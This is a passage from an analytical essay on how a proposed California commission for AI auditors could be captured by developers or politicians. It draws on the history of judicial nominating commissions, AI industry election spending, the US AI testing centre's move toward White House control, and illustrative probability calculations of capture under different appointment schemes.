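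A regulator that depends on a company's data may not know when something is missing. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing for information when it approved the 737 MAX airliner. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about a flight-control system that later played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people. A commission that heard about auditors mainly from developers could be misled in the same way, even if every commissioner were honest.

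Early research on AI companies' influence relied on interviews. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts how the industry might capture AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. These counts reflect the experts' concerns at the time, not how often each kind of influence occurred.

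Later work has counted who sits on the bodies that write the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of the European committee drafting technical standards for the AI Act. It reported in January 2025 that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. This is better evidence than opinions about influence, but it doesn't show whether a different committee would have written stronger standards.

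Hatheway does not consider the US government's own testing body independent of industry either. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and calls itself their "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and funded by a mix of public and philanthropic money. A nominating commission could also find members and technical advice there without asking a developer.

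### AI companies' money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spend money on the elections of the politicians who would appoint commissioners. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. That is about forty times what both sides combined spent on Oklahoma's retention votes in 2024. The fund wants national AI rules in place of separate state laws, and the first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York.

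Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor stronger AI safety rules.

These donors clearly intend to influence policy, but they disagree about what it should be. They could still agree on lenient auditors, or each could try to get a commission that was lenient towards itself and strict with its rivals. Every official who would have appointed someone to a seat on California's draft commission, or held one, gets into office through elections in which such groups can spend.

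### Control of the budget or the reporting line

A government can control an expert body without changing its members if it sets the body's budget or decides whom its staff answer to. A recent example is the federal centre that tests advanced AI models, a unit of the Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the US AI testing centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination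 problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped.

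Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

No one has shown that the White House changed a finding. The reports stopped sometime before August, possibly after Kratsios and Cairncross became involved, but a small office that kept losing its directors might have stopped publishing anyway. The arrangement still makes future interference easier and harder to detect. It is also a reason to be cautious about using government scientists as commissioners or substitute auditors, unless the law protects their jobs and their right to publish.

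The Kansas legislature once openly used a budget to put pressure on the courts. In 2014 it took away the state Supreme Court's power to choose the chief judges of trial courts. The following year it passed a court budget that would become void if judges struck down that change. The Supreme Court struck down the 2014 change anyway in December 2015, and the legislature restored the funding early in 2016 rather than close the courts. A small AI commission would have less bargaining power than the courts had, because few voters would notice if it closed.

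### Abolishing the commission

Missouri politicians who could not get the judges they wanted from the commission have repeatedly tried to change or abolish it. As part of this effort, Leonard Leo tried to have a shortlist rejected in 2007, and a statewide vote followed in 2012.

By then, state senator Jim Lembke had proposed a change to the plan six times in seven years. He told a committee that his amendment would "restore the proper check" between the governor and the courts, according to the News Tribune, a Missouri newspaper. Some of the pressure came from legislators who disliked the redistricting maps that a panel of appellate judges had drawn. IAALS's *Missouri lawmakers may target judiciary* mentions proposals to add citizens to the commission and remove its judge, because trial lawyers were said to dominate the commission.

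Amendment 3, the measure that reached the ballot, would have given the governor a fourth appointee on the seven-member commission and lengthened the shortlist from three names to four. IAALS's *Judges Launch Opposition Campaign in Response to Missouri's Proposed Judicial Selection Amendments* reports that supporters called these "modest changes to increase citizen accountability". Retired Supreme Court judges led the opposition, with help from business and community leaders.

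With four appointees, the governor could have had a majority on the commission that wrote the list, and a fourth name on the list would have made it easier to include a favorite. Voters rejected the amendment by about three to one.

Supporters of the August 2026 amendment in Kansas wanted to reduce lawyers' influence and let voters elect the justices, as they had before 1960 and as 22 other states do, according to Audacy's *Republican lawmakers in Kansas look for ways to change process*. Their democratic argument was serious, since lawyers hold a majority on the Kansas commission. But AP's *Kansas voters reject a proposal seeking to remake the state's top court* (2026) reports that they also wanted a more conservative court that would overturn a 2019 ruling protecting abortion rights. Conservatives had also resented rulings on school funding for at least twenty years.

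Opponents of electing justices warned about campaign money and partisan pressure. They could point to Wisconsin, where voters elect the justices. *Plan to Elect High Court Justices Scrutinized* reports that one race there had cost $51 million and the next was about to cost more. One defender of the commission compared it to gymnastics, where people compete on merit rather than on whom they know or how much money they raise.

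The amendment lost by 387,951 votes to 243,915 in the final count, or 61.4 per cent to 38.6. The Kansas Secretary of State's *State Board of Canvassers Certify 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026) reports that 650,383 people voted in that day's primary, so about 97 per cent of them voted on the amendment. Middlewood (2026), in *What the amendment defeat reveals about Kansas politics*, thinks that many Republicans voted against their own leaders because they wanted some distance between courts and elections. Some may also have voted to protect abortion rights or school funding, and the totals don't show how many people voted for each reason.

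A month later, the dispute returned to Missouri, where Republican legislators had redrawn the congressional map to give their party a chance at seven seats instead of six. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and on 3 September the state Supreme Court ruled that the new map had never properly taken effect. The court restored the old map until voters could decide.

Republican officials responded by attacking the way the state chooses its judges. "The Missouri Plan is done," the state party's executive director said, as quoted in *The courts blocked their gerrymander* (Mock, 2026), an article for a voting-rights site that opposes the new map. Representative Cathy Jo Loy plans to reintroduce a proposal that would let the governor choose judges with the senate's approval. Jason Smith, a member of Congress, wants voters to elect judges.

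Missouri legislators had already drafted two replacements for the commission. The House's *HJR 153* would let the governor choose both trial and appellate judges, subject to senate approval. The Senate's *SJR 122* would have voters elect Supreme Court and appeals judges for twelve-year terms. Supporters of the two proposals can agree to abolish the commission, but they would have to settle on one replacement before asking voters to approve it.

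Critics mainly complain that the plan lets lawyers choose judges who then overrule elected politicians. After the ruling on the map, an aide to a Republican state senator called the judiciary leftist. But Mock counts five Republicans and two Democrats on the court, and a decision against Republicans does not show that anyone captured it. Fitzpatrick's donation records are better evidence for the complaint, but they don't show that a tilt in earlier shortlists affected the ruling.

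Defenders say that Missouri adopted the plan to get party politics out of the courts and that the process is already open. At a 2021 hearing on a similar proposal, summarised by the Missouri House, opponents argued that it would make the selection private until one candidate emerged. According to Governing, some Republicans also see no need for change because they expect the court to become more conservative anyway. A Republican governor can usually find an acceptable name on a list of three.

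Chuck Hatfield, a lawyer involved in the map cases, expects legislators to put another measure on the ballot within the next couple of years, according to a radio report quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Missouri Supreme Court Fight Coming Soon* (2026). He thinks the measure would give the governor more freedom to appoint judges.

Voters do not always protect a commission. Tennessee's rested only on a statute with an expiry date, and legislators let it lapse in 2013. The next year, voters approved a constitutional amendment under which the governor chooses appellate judges and the legislature confirms them. An AI commission created by statute could lapse or be replaced in the same way, and it would not have retired judges to campaign for it.

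### How one appointing official changes the odds

Suppose a seven-member commission decides by majority, and each member independently has a 20 per cent chance of being under a developer's influence. There are 35 ways to choose four people from seven, so the probability that exactly four are captured is 35 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8³, or 2.9 per cent. Adding the probabilities for five, six and seven gives a 3.3 per cent chance that a majority is captured.

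Now suppose that one official appoints five of the seven members, has a 20 per cent chance of being captured, and picks only people who will vote as instructed. The chance of a captured majority is then at least 20 per cent, because capturing the official is enough. It rises to 22.7 per cent if the developer can also win over members one at a time when the official is honest. The table shows results for other numbers of seats under the same assumptions.

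| Seats filled by one official | Chance of a captured majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 14.5% |
| 4 | 22.7% |
| 5 | 22.7% |

The governor would have filled five seats on California's proposed commission under the June text and four under the July text. On these assumptions, the change made no difference to the risk of capture, since four votes are enough. Taking away one more of the governor's seats would have cut that risk by more than a third.

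Appointees do not always do what the person who chose them wants. If each appointee of a captured governor has only an 80 per cent chance of complying, the risk is 18.9 per cent with five seats and 15.2 per cent with four. On that assumption, the July amendment helps a little, but the risk is still more than four times that of a commission whose members are all independent.

The 3.3 per cent figure is optimistic because commissioners may all depend on the same developers for information or future work. Suppose that in one year out of four, an industry campaign raises every member's chance of capture to 50 per cent, and in other years the chance is 10 per cent. Each member's average chance is still 20 per cent, but the risk of a captured majority rises to 12.7 per cent. Dividing the appointments does little to prevent this, so a commission also needs its own sources of information.

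These percentages all depend on an invented starting figure, so the comparison between commissions is more useful than any single number. If the true chance of capturing a governor were 2 per cent, for example, the governor's seats would be much less worrying.

### Defences and what they cost

Having several officials appoint members prevents any one of them from controlling the commission, as Iowa's split of eight, eight and one seats did until 2019. In South Carolina, by contrast, Bannon notes that most members of the nominating commission must be legislators, and the legislature then appoints the judges. But dividing appointments makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame for a bad commission. Each additional official might also leave a seat empty, so the law needs a deadline and a backup for every seat.

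**Staggered terms** delay a takeover but do not prevent one. Arizona staggers its commissioners' four-year terms, but Ducey was in his fifth year as governor when the commission nominated Montgomery. Staggering did not protect Iowa either, because the legislature changed who filled a seat instead of waiting for terms to end. Staggering also keeps bad commissioners in place after voters have replaced the governor who chose them.

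Kansas is the clearest example of how a constitution can protect a commission's role. Its commission used to choose nominees for both the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, but only the Supreme Court's process was in the constitution. In 2013 the legislature changed the Court of Appeals process by ordinary law, and the governor now nominates its judges and the senate confirms them. The commission still chooses Supreme Court nominees because changing that process would have required voters' approval.

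This protection would also make mistakes hard to correct, a serious drawback in a field that changes as quickly as AI. Only the division of seats and the commission's independence should have it, while technical rules stay in ordinary law. In California, an initiative that voters pass as a statute offers intermediate protection, because the legislature usually cannot amend it without voters' approval. But companies can write initiatives too. In 2020, ride-hailing and delivery firms spent about $200 million on one to keep their drivers from being classified as employees.

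Open records can make capture easier to detect. Because CAISSI used to publish its reports, Congress could ask why they had stopped. The emails about Missouri's 2007 shortlist became public only after a legal settlement, too late to affect the appointment. A commission should therefore publish its members' contacts with developers and politicians, and its reasons for each shortlist, within days. Publicity may deter some good applicants, though, and commissioners may have their frank conversations by phone. Some evidence about an auditor's work also has to stay secret.

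A levy that the legislature cannot redirect each year would have protected CAISSI better than an annual $10 million, and it would make a threat like the one in Kansas in 2015 harder to carry out. But it would also remove a legitimate way to discipline a commission that did poor work or that developers had already captured. Fixing the budget for five years, and publishing a review before setting the next one, would limit that problem, although politicians would regain some influence as the review approached.

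A supermajority rule requiring five of seven votes for a shortlist would cut the chance that independently captured members control the shortlist from 3.3 to 0.5 per cent. If a governor fills four seats, the chance of capture would fall from 22.7 to about 10 per cent, because a captured governor would need one more ally. But three members could then block any shortlist, and the chance that at least three are independently captured is 14.8 per cent. The rule therefore makes capture easier for a developer that would rather have no auditor. It needs a default that a minority cannot exploit, such as letting a court choose from the applicants who passed the competence test.

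**Members chosen by lot.** California already uses a lottery to fill part of its redistricting commission. State auditors narrow the applicants to 60, divided equally among Democrats, Republicans and everyone else. Legislative leaders can strike up to 24 names, and a random draw from the rest fills eight of the 14 seats. Those eight members choose the other six.

A governor could not have used this system to place an ally on the commission the way Ducey could in Arizona. Anyone who wanted to influence the result would have to influence the pool, which is harder when auditors screen it and both parties can remove names. For AI, the state would need a pool of people who can judge technical evidence and have no serious ties to developers. If developers influenced half the people in a large pool, a random draw of seven would give those people a majority half the time. A lottery can also leave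 out the only biosecurity expert, so the draw should fill separate seats for each kind of expertise, even though this makes each pool smaller and easier to influence.
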